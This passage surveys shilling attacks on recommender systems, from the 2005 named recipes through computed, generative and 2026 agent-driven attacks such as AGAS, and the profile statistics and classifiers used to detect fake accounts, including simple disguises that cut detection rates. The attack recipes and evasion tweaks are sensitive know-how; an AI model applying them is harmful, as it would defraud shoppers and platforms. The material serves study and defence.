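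To study detection, Lam and Riedl measured the average error of predictions against ratings they had held back. The worst attack raised it by only 0.023 stars, because an attack on 22 of 3,404 films leaves nearly all the other predictions unchanged, even when predictions for the targets move by more than a star. Users would be unlikely to notice a change of this size, especially as MovieLens displayed predictions in half-star steps. But some of the increases were as large as the differences that researchers call significant when they compare algorithms, so an alert operator might spot them. Lam and Riedl concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject their hypothesis about detection. They advised operators to watch for sharp changes in accuracy but not to rely on them.

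For the user-based recommender, films with few ratings were the easiest to push onto lists, and the number of ratings accounted for 87% of the variation between films. How much users disagreed about a film made no difference. This is a problem for operators because new products have few ratings and are also the ones sellers most want to push. Lam and Riedl suggested getting early ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers.

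With 100 fake profiles, the attacker's accounts outnumbered the genuine raters on 11 of the 22 target films. The average effect would probably have been smaller if the targets had been well-known films.

In an earlier experiment, Cosley, Lam and colleagues showed manipulated predictions to people, who tended to rate films towards those predictions. Genuine users who see an inflated prediction may then add inflated ratings of their own, which could spread the harm.

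### The named attacks

Robin Burke, Bamshad Mobasher and colleagues at DePaul University in Chicago catalogued the attacks from these experiments in a 2005 workshop paper, *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*. They named the random and average attacks after Lam and Riedl's two bots and sketched new ones. They then compared attacks by what the attacker has to know and by how many accounts and ratings the attack takes. In experiments on the smaller MovieLens table, which has 943 users, they attacked 50 films one at a time and measured the effect on a sample of 50 users.

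The attacks below are all push attacks except love/hate, which works best as a nuke attack. The figures for the random and average attacks come from Lam and Riedl, and the segment figure comes from Williams and colleagues.

| Attack | Selected items | Filler ratings | What the attacker must know | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Around the site's overall average | The overall average | 1.3% attack: 0.83 stars user-based, 0.07 item-based |
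| Average | None | Around each item's own average | The average of every filler item | 1.3% attack: 1.30 stars user-based, 0.47 item-based |
| Bandwagon | A few bestsellers, rated 5 | As in the random attack | Which items are popular | Close to the average attack |
| Segment | A few items that one audience loves, rated 5 | All 1 | What that audience loves | 1% attack: 0.6 stars item-based, within that audience |
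| Love/hate | None | All 5, with the target at 1 | Nothing | User-based: nearly twice the shift of an average nuke attack |

The average attack needed less knowledge than Lam and Riedl's version suggested. Their bots rated every film, but the DePaul group found that filler ratings for about 3% of the films, roughly 50, worked just as well on user-based filtering. Williams and colleagues report that the random attack, however, usually needed ratings for almost every film.

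The bandwagon attack doesn't require the attacker to know average ratings, only which items are bestsellers, and bestseller lists are public. Each fake profile gives the bestsellers a 5. Since most people have rated them, the fake has rated items in common with almost every user. In the group's comparisons on user-based filtering, the bandwagon attack moved predictions nearly as far as the average attack, and at a 10% attack size it put the target on more top-N lists.

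The love/hate attack is unusual because it needs no knowledge at all. It works partly because the prediction formula uses how far a neighbour's rating of the target is from that neighbour's own mean. If a fake account gives 50 filler films an average of 3.6 and the target a 1, the target sits about 2.5 stars below the account's mean. If the filler ratings are all 5, the gap grows to 3.9. The account can still become a neighbour, since it correlates positively with anyone who, on balance, rated the filler films above their own average. The reversed version, with low filler ratings and a high target rating, did worse as a push attack than even the random attack. The researchers attributed such differences to the scarcity of low ratings in MovieLens, which gives each one a large effect. Against item-based filtering, love/hate failed completely.

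The Dublin group used the same feature of the formula to push items. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the ratings. In one of the group's designs, each fake account rated well-known films 2 if people generally liked them and 1 if they didn't, and gave the target a 5. In a 2% attack with 100 ratings per fake account, this put the target on the top-ten lists of 65% of users, compared with 3% for an average attack with equally long profiles.

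### Why the segment attack works on item-based filtering

Since an item-based recommender works from Ana's own ratings of films similar to T, the attacker has to change which films count as similar.

The similarity between two films adds up one product for every user who rated both:

$$(r_{u,i} - \bar r_u)(r_{u,j} - \bar r_u)$$

The recommender then scales the total to lie between −1 and 1. A fake account contributes a lot only if it rated both films far from its own mean, which it can't do in an average attack. Suppose a fake has 50 filler ratings averaging 3.6 and a 5 for T, so its mean is about 3.6. T is 1.4 above that mean and a popular film it rated 4.2 is 0.6 above it, giving a product of about 0.8. The account ties T weakly to all the films that people generally like, and no more strongly to Ana's favourites than to anyone else's. Burke and colleagues had noticed in early 2005 that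 ratings have almost no effect on item similarities when they hardly vary from one fake profile to the next.

If the fake profile instead gives 5 to T and to five horror films, and 1 to 50 filler films, its mean rating falls to 1.4. T and the horror films are each 3.6 above that mean, so every pairing of T with a horror film contributes 12.8, sixteen times as much as before. Each pairing of T with a filler film contributes −1.5, which makes that film less similar to T. For someone who loves horror, the films most similar to T are now ones she rated 4 or 5, so her predicted rating for T is between 4 and 5. Someone who hates horror gets a low prediction, but this doesn't hurt the attacker.

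The segment attack grew out of an attack on a single user that Mobasher and colleagues had considered first, in which the fake profiles rate that person's favourite items together with the target item. This was effective, but an attacker would need to know each victim's tastes and build new profiles for each of them. The segment attack instead aims at a group of users whose tastes are easy to guess. An early version was also meant to demote competing products in the same genre. Burke and colleagues pointed out that fake profiles that gave the competitors low ratings would no longer resemble fans of the genre, and the version the group went on to test only promotes the target item.

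To test an attack aimed at one audience, Mobasher and colleagues took five horror films, including *Psycho* and *Jaws*, and defined the audience as people who had given at least three of them a 4 or 5. Williams and colleagues found that about ten fake accounts shifted ratings for this audience by 0.6 stars, though the average effect over all users was unremarkable. Average and bandwagon attacks ten times as large put the target on at most about 3% of item-based lists, even when the lists had 50 places. The effect on the audience grew with the number of horror films its members had liked, but two films in common were enough for a strong effect. The group got similar results with an audience built around Harrison Ford's films.

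Lam and Riedl's advice to prefer item-based filtering lasted about a year. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), by the DePaul group, described both user-based and item-based filtering as highly vulnerable to specific attacks. The group saw more promise in methods that don't compare profiles directly. In *Model-Based Collaborative Filtering as a Defense Against Profile Injection Attacks*, Mobasher et al. sorted users into groups with similar tastes and made predictions from the groups, which held up considerably better than nearest neighbours. When Williams and colleagues tested one such method, the shift in predictions from the segment attack levelled off once fakes passed 5% of users, while on item-based filtering it kept growing.

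### How far the results carry

Both Lam and Riedl and the DePaul group ran all their experiments on ratings from one film site, MovieLens, whose users rate a lot of films. In the smaller dataset, every user has rated at least 20 films, and the average is 106. A shop's customers leave far fewer ratings, and it isn't obvious whether this makes attacks easier or harder. When each item has fewer genuine ratings, fake profiles can outvote them more easily, but the fakes also have less in common with each customer.

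Attack sizes are hard to transfer to larger sites for a similar reason. A 1% attack on a site with ten million users would take 100,000 accounts, but if fakes only have to outnumber the target's genuine raters, a handful could be enough to attack an obscure book. A dataset of 943 people is too small to show which is true of a large site.

The designs also favour the attacker. For each pairing of attack and algorithm, Williams and colleagues chose the amount of filler that produced the largest shift, which a real attacker would have to guess. Lam and Riedl's bots rated all 3,404 films, which no genuine user does. The simulated operators leave every fake profile in the ratings table, although later in the same paper Williams and colleagues trained a classifier that caught their own segment profiles.

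These simulations treated accounts as free. Lam and Riedl listed obstacles an attacker would face, such as picture puzzles at sign-up, but left them out of their analysis. Mobasher and colleagues argued that an attack with few, short profiles would be more practical, since a site may limit how fast anyone can build them. Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre (2007), in *Attacking Recommender Systems*, went further and weighed an attacker's gains against the money the attack would cost. A dishonest seller would make the same comparison, because whether a shift of 1.3 stars is worthwhile depends on the price of an account and the profit on a sale.

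User-based filtering still looks easier to attack than item-based filtering. Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, the page for a 2025 podcast episode, says that as few as 500 fake profiles can affect user-based filtering and that item-based filtering takes far more. The attack recipes carry over less well to the tables of clicks and purchases that many papers from 2025 and 2026 use. When a table holds only ones and zeros, there are no filler ratings to choose, so the random and average attacks become the same and the love/hate attack is no longer possible. The bandwagon and segment attacks are reduced to choosing which popular or related items each fake profile clicks on. A "random attack" in a recent comparison is therefore weaker than Lam and Riedl's RandomBot, and its score can't be compared with the 0.83 stars they measured.

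## Experiments with computed and machine-generated fake profiles

In earlier experiments, researchers wrote the pattern of a fake profile by hand and then measured its effect. By 2016 they were instead specifying the effect they wanted and having a computer search for the fake ratings that came closest to producing it. From about 2020 they also trained neural networks to generate profiles modelled on real users, and by 2026 some attacks used language models to choose the ratings.

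### The two-level problem

The search is awkward because the recommender trains on the fake ratings. To find out how good a set of fake profiles is, the attacker has to train a recommender on it and then look at the lists that come out. If $F$ is the table of fake ratings and $\theta$ stands for the recommender's parameters, the problem is

$$\max_F \ \text{HitRatio}_T(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \big[\text{error}_\theta(\text{genuine ratings}) + \text{error}_\theta(F)\big]$$

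The upper level chooses the fake ratings, and the lower level trains the model on them.

The one-number model in which three fake accounts raised Ana's score for T from 1.0 to 3.4 has both levels. There, the fakes had an embedding of 1, the same as Ana's. Suppose the attacker can give them some other embedding $a$ through the way they rate other films. The best-fitting embedding for T is then

$$q_T = \frac{2 \times (-2) + 3 \times 2a}{2 + 3a^2} = \frac{6a - 4}{3a^2 + 2}$$

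| Embedding of the fakes ($a$) | Embedding of T | Ana's score for T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.36 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 3.4 |
| 1.7 | 0.58 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 3.4 |

Fakes with a stronger taste than Ana's pull T further, but only up to a point. If their embedding is 4, an embedding of just 0.5 for T is enough to fit their high rating, so training doesn't push T's embedding higher. The most effective embedding for the fakes is 1.7, a value that a search finds but no recipe would suggest.

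Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, point out that trying every possible table of ones and zeros is infeasible in a real search. With ten fake accounts and the 1,682 films in the smaller MovieLens table, the number of possible tables has more than 5,000 digits. Researchers therefore start from some set of fake profiles and improve it in small steps, retraining the model as they go.

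Small steps need a goal that changes smoothly, and the hit ratio doesn't. It stays the same until the target enters somebody's list, and then it jumps. Tang and colleagues maximise a smooth substitute instead:

$$\sum_{u} \log \frac{e^{\hat r_{u,T}}}{\sum_i e^{\hat r_{u,i}}}$$

The fraction approaches 1 when user $u$'s score for T is far above the scores for all other items.

The procedure also requires access to the recommender's internals and many rounds of retraining, which no platform gives outsiders. The attacker therefore trains a substitute model, usually called a surrogate, and hopes that profiles that work against it will also work against the real system. Researchers call this transfer, and it works only to the extent that the two models are similar.

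### The first computed attacks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, worked out near-optimal attacks on two standard ways of training a factorisation model. They assumed that the attacker knows the ratings, the algorithm and its settings, following Kerckhoffs' principle in security that a defender should assume the enemy knows the system. They thought this assumption was less extreme than it sounds, since an insider could reveal the algorithm.

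In their model, the attacker can add a certain share of fake users, each of whom rates at most a fixed number of items within the normal range. The attacker may want to ruin all predictions, to raise or lower the predicted ratings of chosen items, or to do some of both. One version rewards the attacker for raising an item's predicted ratings while disturbing other predictions as little as possible, so that the operator is less likely to notice. The method optimises only the ratings and picks at random which items each fake account rates.

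To promote an item, Li and colleagues try to raise the total of its predicted ratings. Later attacks targeted recommendation lists directly. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) presents the first such attack on factorisation models. The attack finds the genuine users who matter most for a particular target item by using influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one piece of its training data changed.

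In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018), Fang, Gong and colleagues had already extended the approach to recommenders that treat ratings as links in a network of users and items. They say that eBay and Huawei's app store use such systems, and report that their attack beat the existing ones. Huang and colleagues extended the approach to deep-learning recommenders in 2021. The survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024) also lists attacks on recommenders that use knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about items.

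### Two faults in the early work

Tang and colleagues examined four earlier attempts to compute fake profiles and found the same two faults in all of them.

The first was mathematical. When a fake rating changes slightly, the attacker's loss $L$ (lower is better for the attacker) changes in two ways:

$$\frac{dL}{dF} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial F} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta^*} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial F}$$

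The first term treats the trained model as fixed, and the second accounts for how retraining changes it. Ana's score for T is her embedding times T's embedding. No fake rating appears in that product, so the first term is zero and the attack works entirely through the second. Tang and colleagues say that earlier studies left out the second term. That can't be wholly true of Li and colleagues, whose derivation accounts for how the items' embeddings respond, although it treats the genuine users' embeddings as fixed.

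Computing both terms exactly takes a lot of time and memory, because the attacker must record the stand-in model's whole training. Tang and colleagues proposed two shortcuts, and found that even attacks using the approximate calculation did much more damage than attacks that left out one term.

The second fault was that the earlier studies tested their attacks on the same model they had used as a stand-in. This gives an upper limit on what an attacker with inside knowledge could do, but outsiders have to rely on the attack transferring to a different model. Tang and colleagues tested transfer on records of people checking in at venues, and warned that an attack that succeeds against its stand-in may fail against another model.

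The attack that Lin, Chen and colleagues tested in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) later illustrated their warning. On Amazon ratings of tools, it put the target item on the top-ten lists of about 71% of users of one factorisation model. Against another factorisation model and a neural network, the same profiles put it on the lists of fewer than 1% of users.

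### Profiles modelled on real users

A fake profile can also start from a genuine one. In 2020, Lin and colleagues introduced AUSH, which takes a real user's ratings as the filler and uses a neural network, the generator, to add ratings consistent with them for a few selected items. AUSH trains the generator against a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell the fake profiles from real ones. Together they form a generative adversarial network.

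In AUSH, the attacker needs real profiles to copy but knows nothing about the recommender and doesn't use a stand-in for it. The experiment added 50 fake accounts, an attack size of about 5%, to the smaller MovieLens dataset, each with 94 ratings. Some of the targets were random films, and others had at most one genuine rating. The table gives the share of all users who had the target in their top ten, next to the best result from a hand-written attack.

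| Recommender | Random films: AUSH | Random films: best hand-written | Nearly unrated films: AUSH | Nearly unrated films: best hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 18.5% | 17.9% (average) | 50.6% | 52.8% (random) |
| Neural factorisation | 17.0% | 11.1% (average) | 34.2% | 22.6% (random) |
| User-based neural network | 20.1% | 2.3% (average) | 48.9% | 54.2% (segment) |
| Item-based neural network | 9.9% | 10.3% (average) | 23.7% | 11.0% (average) |

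Recipes that take minutes to write beat AUSH in three of the eight comparisons, and one nearly matched it in a fourth. But the winning recipe varied, and an attacker who doesn't know the recommendation algorithm can't tell which to use. AUSH never did badly in any comparison. Two general-purpose adversarial networks, tested in the same paper without adaptation to recommenders, mostly did worse than the random attack.

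Leg-UP, the 2022 paper's system, combined AUSH's use of real profiles with the stand-in method and one of Tang and colleagues' shortcuts. It also learned a separate cutoff between four and five stars for each fake account, because a picky person and a generous one give different ratings to films they like equally. The attacker knows every rating but not the recommender. Lin and colleagues ran 42 tests, one for each pairing of seven datasets and six recommenders, with 50 fake accounts in each. Leg-UP had the highest hit ratio in 30 of them. The segment attack from 2005 came first in eight and was among the top two in 28.

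Leg-UP's success depended heavily on the recommender it attacked. The table shows the share of users whose top ten recommendations included the target item.

| Recommender | MovieLens (943 users) | FilmTrust (780 users) | Amazon car products (2,928 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD (factorisation) | 86% | 96% | 88% |
| NMF (factorisation) | 25% | 34% | 16% |
| NeuMF (neural network) | 18% | 45% | 33% |
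| User-based neural network | 65% | 100% | 64% |
| Item-based neural network | 1% | 72% | 100% |
| Slope One (item differences) | 58% | 41% | 11% |

The high figures for Amazon car products are less surprising given that the average product there has about 11 ratings. An attack with 50 fake profiles therefore outnumbers a typical product's genuine raters by more than four to one.

The choice of stand-in could matter as much as the attack. On the tools data, profiles computed on one stand-in put the target on 0.4% of the user-based network's lists, and profiles computed on another put it on all of them. Lin and colleagues concluded that changing the stand-in usually makes little difference, and their other results mostly support this, but an outsider can't know when the choice will matter.

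The discriminator, which was meant to make the fake accounts harder to detect, also reduced the attack's reach. Without it, Leg-UP's hit ratio against NeuMF on MovieLens rose from 18% to 56%, so the attacker has to trade reach for stealth.

### Attacks since 2025

The latest attacks replace the adversarial network with newer kinds of generator. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, August 2025) presents DLDA, which uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. DLDA trains a network to remove noise from the embeddings of real users. To create a fake user's embedding, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the embeddings of the target and of a real user who interacted with it. An extra penalty keeps the fake users from resembling one another. DLDA then turns each embedding into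 a list of items the fake account clicks on.

Qiao and colleagues set the attack size at 1% and trained DLDA on a random quarter of the data. They counted a hit if a target appeared in a user's top 50. The target model was NGCF, a neural network that works on the links between users and items, and the data was a MovieLens table with 6,038 users. For unpopular films, DLDA's hit ratio was 0.83%, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier attack and 0.04% with no attack. The paper reports a 112.82% improvement over that earlier attack.

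Most commercial recommenders also use personal attributes such as age, sex and occupation, and a fake account that has only ratings may have little effect on them. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, September 2025) describes a method that takes a set of attributes from a real user and generates ratings to match. None of the five target films had appeared on any user's top-five list before the attack. With 50 fake accounts on the smaller MovieLens table, the most successful of them reached the lists of 52% to 61% of users, depending on the version.

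The method proved fragile when Wang and Du tested it on two variants of NeuMF. The hit ratio was below 0.5% against the variant that gives the user's attributes their own direct routes to the prediction and so relies less on the ratings. The attack also had no real effect on recommenders that use only ratings. Wang and Du concluded that it succeeds only if the stand-in handles attributes much as the real system does. They also noted that against NeuMF most of the six training rounds produced profiles with little or no effect. They could test every round, but an attacker would have to guess which one to use.

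In 2026 several groups used agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, for these attacks. Agent4SR, which Gu and colleagues presented at the WSDM conference, gives each fake account its own agent. AgentAttack uses a language model to select from profiles that older methods generated. In September 2026 *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* introduced AGAS, in which one coordinating agent directs a group of fake accounts and adjusts the campaign as results come in. AGAS needs no prior training, and one campaign took about 24 minutes of computing.

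The AGAS paper reruns several older attacks under matched conditions, so it is the best available comparison across the decade. The figures are the share of test users whose top ten included an unpopular target film.

| Attack | MovieLens-100K | Netflix | Genome 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.18% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Random (hand-written) | 0.41% | 0.18% | 0.07% |
| Bandwagon (hand-written) | 0.62% | 0.27% | 0.12% |
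| Li and colleagues (2016) | 1.15% | 0.55% | 0.28% |
| AUSH (2020) | 1.06% | 0.42% | 0.19% |
| Agent4SR (2026) | 1.27% | 0.63% | 0.29% |
| AgentAttack (2026) | 1.36% | 0.61% | 0.27% |
| AGAS (2026) | 4.00% | 1.82% | 0.82% |

Genome 2021 is a newer collection of film ratings. AGAS roughly tripled the next best result on all three datasets, and its designers report that it evaded the detectors they tried. The size of its lead is uncertain. When they ran all three agent attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS reached 4.2% of users, AgentAttack 3.5% and Agent4SR 3.4%. They don't specify which dataset they used for that comparison. With Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, all three fell to around 2%.

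### Large gains on small numbers

Papers in this field usually report how much an attack improves on its predecessors, but a large improvement can still reach very few people. DLDA's 0.83% is about 50 of the 6,038 users, fewer than the roughly 60 fake accounts the attack used at an attack size of 1%. A film ranked as low as fiftieth counted as a hit, but half the users in Lam and Riedl's logs had stopped looking by the fortieth film.

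The improvement also obscures how little some attacks change the result. On the smaller MovieLens table, DLDA reached 3.67% with the LightCCF recommender, but the targets were already at 3.43% without an attack. In another pairing on that table, the random attack reached 3.68% and DLDA 3.89%.

AGAS did better, reaching 4% of users on MovieLens-100K. That would be about 38 of 943 users, compared with fewer than two who would have seen the film without an attack. Attack sizes in the paper ranged from 0.5% to 3%, or 5 to 28 accounts there. If the proportions held on a site with millions of customers, a seller might well pay for such an attack, but it would also need more accounts. On Genome 2021, the same attack reached fewer than 1% of users.

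These numbers are hard to reconcile with the hit ratios of 50% and more in the AUSH and Leg-UP experiments. In its designers' test on MovieLens, AUSH got nearly unrated films recommended to 50.6% of users. In the 2026 comparison on the same dataset, it got unpopular films recommended to 1.06%. The most likely reason is that the tests used different kinds of recommender. AUSH's designers attacked models that predict star ratings and then list the films with the highest predictions. If a film has one genuine rating and 50 fake five-star ratings, its prediction can easily be higher than those of famous films that many people have rated three or four. The 2026 tests used tables of ones and zeros, in which a famous film has hundreds of ones, so adding 50 for an obscure film has little effect. The earlier tests also used an attack size of about 5%.

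The absolute hit ratio therefore depends more on the experimental set-up than on the attack. The recent single-digit figures are more relevant to services that work from clicks and purchases, while the older results still apply to review sites that rank by predicted stars, at least for items with very few ratings.

Recent comparisons also omit the segment attack, the strongest of the hand-designed attacks. It came second in the Leg-UP tests, but the only simple baselines in the DLDA and AGAS papers are the random and bandwagon attacks. None of these comparisons measures how well a segment attack works on binary data.

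### What the attacker has to know

Most of these attacks, including the ones described as black-box, assume a lot of data about the recommender's users.

| Attack | Data about users | Knowledge of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2016) | All ratings | Algorithm and settings |
| Tang and colleagues (2020) | All or some of the data | None, uses a stand-in |
| AUSH (2020) | Real profiles to copy | None |
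| Leg-UP (2022) | All ratings | None, uses a stand-in |
| DLDA (2025) | A random quarter of the interactions | None |
| Wang and Du (2025) | Ratings and personal attributes | How it handles attributes |
| AGAS (2026) | The ratings table | None, but watches its own accounts' lists |

Tang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to public data such as Amazon reviews, Twitter follows and Quora upvotes. The Leg-UP paper adds the review sites Yelp and Dianping, where a user's page lists past ratings. An attacker can collect this data but not a shop's purchase and click logs. If the recommender learns from those logs, the attacker can't get even the random quarter that DLDA uses. Reviews aren't a random sample either, because they come only from people who chose to write them. Personal attributes are even harder to get, because few sites publish their customers' ages and occupations.

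AGAS replaces some of this knowledge with feedback. After each round, its accounts check their own recommendations, and the coordinator uses the target's position to decide what to do next. The experiments ran for 18 rounds. A live service might update its model only once a day or once a week, so the attacker would have to wait that long to learn whether each round had worked. In 2022, Lin and colleagues made a similar objection to an earlier attack that learned by trial and error, arguing that most recommenders don't give an attacker regular feedback.

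The experiments also ignore the cost of submitting ratings. The Leg-UP paper notes that some shops accept ratings only from people who have bought the product, and it limits the length of its fake profiles for that reason. Even so, an attack using 50 accounts with 90 ratings each would require 4,500 purchases in such a shop to promote one item.

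## Detectors that judge each account by its ratings

Most of these attack experiments left the fake profiles in the ratings table, but a real operator can try to find and remove them before making recommendations. The oldest detectors check accounts one at a time, comparing each account's ratings with everyone else's. They need no information about the person behind an account, so researchers could build and test them using only a public ratings table.

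### Measuring a detector

Suppose a site has 1,000 accounts, 50 of them fake, and a detector flags 40 of the fakes and 20 genuine accounts.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also recall or sensitivity) | Share of fake accounts that the detector flags | 40 of 50 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of genuine accounts that it flags | 20 of 950 = 2.1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged accounts that are fake | 40 of 60 = 67% |

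F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number, and it is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

Precision also depends on how rare fakes are, so the same detector gets a lower F1 on a site with fewer of them. Williams, a member of the DePaul group, reported specificity instead of precision in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2006). Specificity is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. Williams made this choice because precision doesn't show what share of genuine users the recommender loses when it ignores everyone the detector flags.

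### Statistics of a single profile

Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed two of the standard statistics in 2005. The first is rating deviation from mean agreement, or RDMA. It measures how far an account's ratings are from each item's average, and gives more weight to items that few people have rated:

$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i} \frac{|r_{u,i} - \bar r_i|}{n_i}$$

Here $N_u$ is the number of items that user $u$ has rated, $\bar r_i$ is item $i$'s average rating, and $n_i$ is its number of ratings. The idea is that a fake account gives an unusual rating to an item with few raters, so the account's RDMA should be high.

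In the example with Ana, Ben, Cy and three fake accounts, each fake has a lower RDMA than Ben, a genuine user. The fakes' ratings of films A to D are each a sixth of a star from the average, and each film has six ratings, so each adds 0.028 to the sum. T has five ratings, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, which average 3.4. A fake's 5 is 1.6 stars away and adds 1.6 ÷ 5 = 0.32. The fake's RDMA is therefore (4 × 0.028 + 0.32) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.086. Ben gave A to D the same ratings, but his 1 for T is 2.4 stars from the average, so his RDMA is 0.118. The fakes' ratings have moved T's average closer to 5 than to 1, which makes the genuine raters look more unusual than the fakes.

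RDMA would have worked if the table had only one fake, because the fake would score 0.228 and Ben 0.139. With two fakes, the fakes and Ben tie at 0.132.

The DePaul group added two variants. Weighted degree of agreement does not divide by $N_u$, and weighted deviation from mean agreement (WDMA) divides by $n_i^2$ instead of $n_i$, which puts even more weight on rarely rated items. Neither helps in this example, because Ben still scores higher than the fakes on both.

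The second statistic from 2005 is the average similarity between an account and its nearest neighbours, called DegSim. Accounts made from one recipe should have unusually close neighbours, namely one another. The DePaul group also measured how far a profile's length is from the average:

$$\text{LengthVar}_u = \frac{|N_u - \bar N|}{\sum_k (N_k - \bar N)^2}$$

The denominator is the same for everyone, so this measure ranks accounts by how unusual their number of ratings is. Few people enter a thousand ratings by hand, so an account with that many may be automated.

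These general statistics had trouble telling fakes from real people with odd tastes, especially when profiles were short. The group therefore designed features around particular recipes. For the average attack, the method takes each top-rated item in a profile in turn, supposes that it is the target, and measures how closely the remaining ratings follow the item averages. It keeps the smallest result:

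$$\text{MeanVar}_u = \min_t \frac{1}{N_u - 1}\sum_{i \neq t} (r_{u,i} - \bar r_i)^2$$

A low value is suspicious because real people disagree with the average on some items. In the next table, DegSim uses each account's two nearest neighbours.

| Account | RDMA (high is suspicious) | DegSim (high is suspicious) | MeanVar (low is suspicious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.083 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Ben | 0.118 | 0.90 | 1.46 |
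| Cy | 0.163 | 0.83 | 1.63 |
| Each fake | 0.086 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

An operator using RDMA would remove Cy first and then Ben. DegSim ranks the fakes highest, with Ana close behind, and MeanVar clearly separates the fakes from the other accounts.

To detect the segment attack, the group used the gap between the average rating of a profile's top-rated items and the average of its other ratings, which it called filler mean target difference (FMTD). A segment profile contains only 5s and 1s, so its gap is 4, the largest possible on a five-star scale, compared with 2.7 for Ana.

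### How much each statistic reveals

Williams measured how well each feature separates fake from genuine profiles by its information gain, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about whether an account is fake. In a 5% attack on the smaller MovieLens ratings table, that uncertainty is 0.276 bits, which is the gain a perfect feature would have. The table gives each feature's gain as a percentage of that maximum, averaged over profiles with filler ratings for between 3% and 100% of the films. The love/hate column is for a nuke attack.

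| Feature | Random | Average | Bandwagon | Segment | Love/hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LengthVar | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| WDMA | 90% | 86% | 90% | 83% | 88% |
| RDMA | 87% | 83% | 87% | 87% | 90% |
| DegSim | 58% | 42% | 65% | 65% | 56% |
| MeanVar | 36% | 34% | 36% | 80% | 72% |
| FMTD | 47% | 68% | 47% | 100% | 100% |

FMTD perfectly separates segment and love/hate profiles from genuine ones. MeanVar is less informative about the average attack, which the group designed it to detect, than about any other attack.

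Profile length detects fake users so well partly because of the test design. Five of the eight profile lengths tested were 336 films or more, over three times what an average MovieLens user rates. An attacker has no reason to rate that many, because about 50 filler ratings are enough for an average attack on user-based filtering. A fake profile of that length is shorter than the average genuine one, and nearly every feature is less useful for detecting it.

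RDMA scores high despite failing in Ana's table, probably because in a large table it detects fake accounts by their filler ratings rather than their target ratings. A rating one star away from a film's average adds 0.11 to the sum if the film has nine ratings, but only 0.003 if it has 377. Real people mostly rate well-known films, while randomly chosen filler includes many obscure ones.

### Classifiers trained on known attacks

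A classifier learns from profiles labelled as fake or genuine how to combine the features into one decision. Williams used 15 features and split the MovieLens ratings in half. Williams trained the classifier on the first half, with fakes from 19 simulated attacks added, and tested it on the second half, with new fakes. For the segment attack, the training fakes targeted fans of Harrison Ford and the test fakes targeted horror fans, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorising film titles. Williams assumed that all the original MovieLens users were genuine.

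The results depended on the recipe, the length of the profiles and the number of fakes.

| Attack | Short profiles (3% filler) | As the attack grows |
|---|---|---|
| Random, bandwagon | Easy to detect | Detection slowly gets worse |
| Average | Harder to detect | Detection slowly gets worse as a push attack, stays about the same as a nuke attack |
| Segment | Very hard to detect at 0.5% attack size | Detection improves |
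| Love/hate | Very hard to detect in small attacks | Detection improves a lot |

Williams thought the first three attacks became harder to detect because many fakes change what counts as normal, as they did to T's average in the small example. Segment and love/hate profiles are so alike that adding more makes them easier to detect.

The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of genuine users. When the recommender ignored those users, its average error rose from 0.7742 to 0.7772 stars, which was not a statistically significant difference. This suggests that most users lose little accuracy, but the average could hide a larger loss for a few. Williams noted that collaborative filtering is good at finding people who share an unusual taste, and that a detector may have difficulty distinguishing users with unusual tastes from attackers. If the wrongly flagged users mostly have unusual tastes, the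 people who lose their best neighbours will be others with unusual tastes.

Williams also compared how well the detectors protected a user-based recommender when fakes had short profiles. Without a detector, a 5% attack raised the target's predicted rating by 1.4 stars. The 2005 algorithm by Chirita and colleagues at least halved the effect of small average attacks. The classifier did better than that algorithm against all but the largest average and random attacks. It nearly neutralised segment attacks of 3% but did worse than the older algorithm against smaller ones.

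In another test, a decision tree built on the same features classified each profile as genuine or identified the attack recipe behind it, with 97.4% accuracy. That is less impressive than it sounds, because only 10.5% of the training profiles were fake, so calling every profile genuine would have scored 89.5%. The tree mostly erred by confusing random attacks with bandwagon attacks, which differ only in their ratings of a few bestsellers.

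### Small changes to a known recipe

An attacker who knows about the classifier can alter the recipe. Williams tried three disguises on the random and average attacks:

- Noise injection adds a small random number to each filler rating.
- User shifting moves all of one account's filler ratings up or down by a random amount, so that the fakes resemble one another less.
- Target shifting gives the target a 4 instead of a 5.

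Target shifting barely affected detection. The other two changes reduced it considerably, particularly for short profiles, where they cut the detection rate for the average push attack by more than 37%. For nuke attacks, the rate fell by more than 30% with the average recipe and more than 50% with the random one. These changes are very simple, and the classifier had already been trained on the original recipes.

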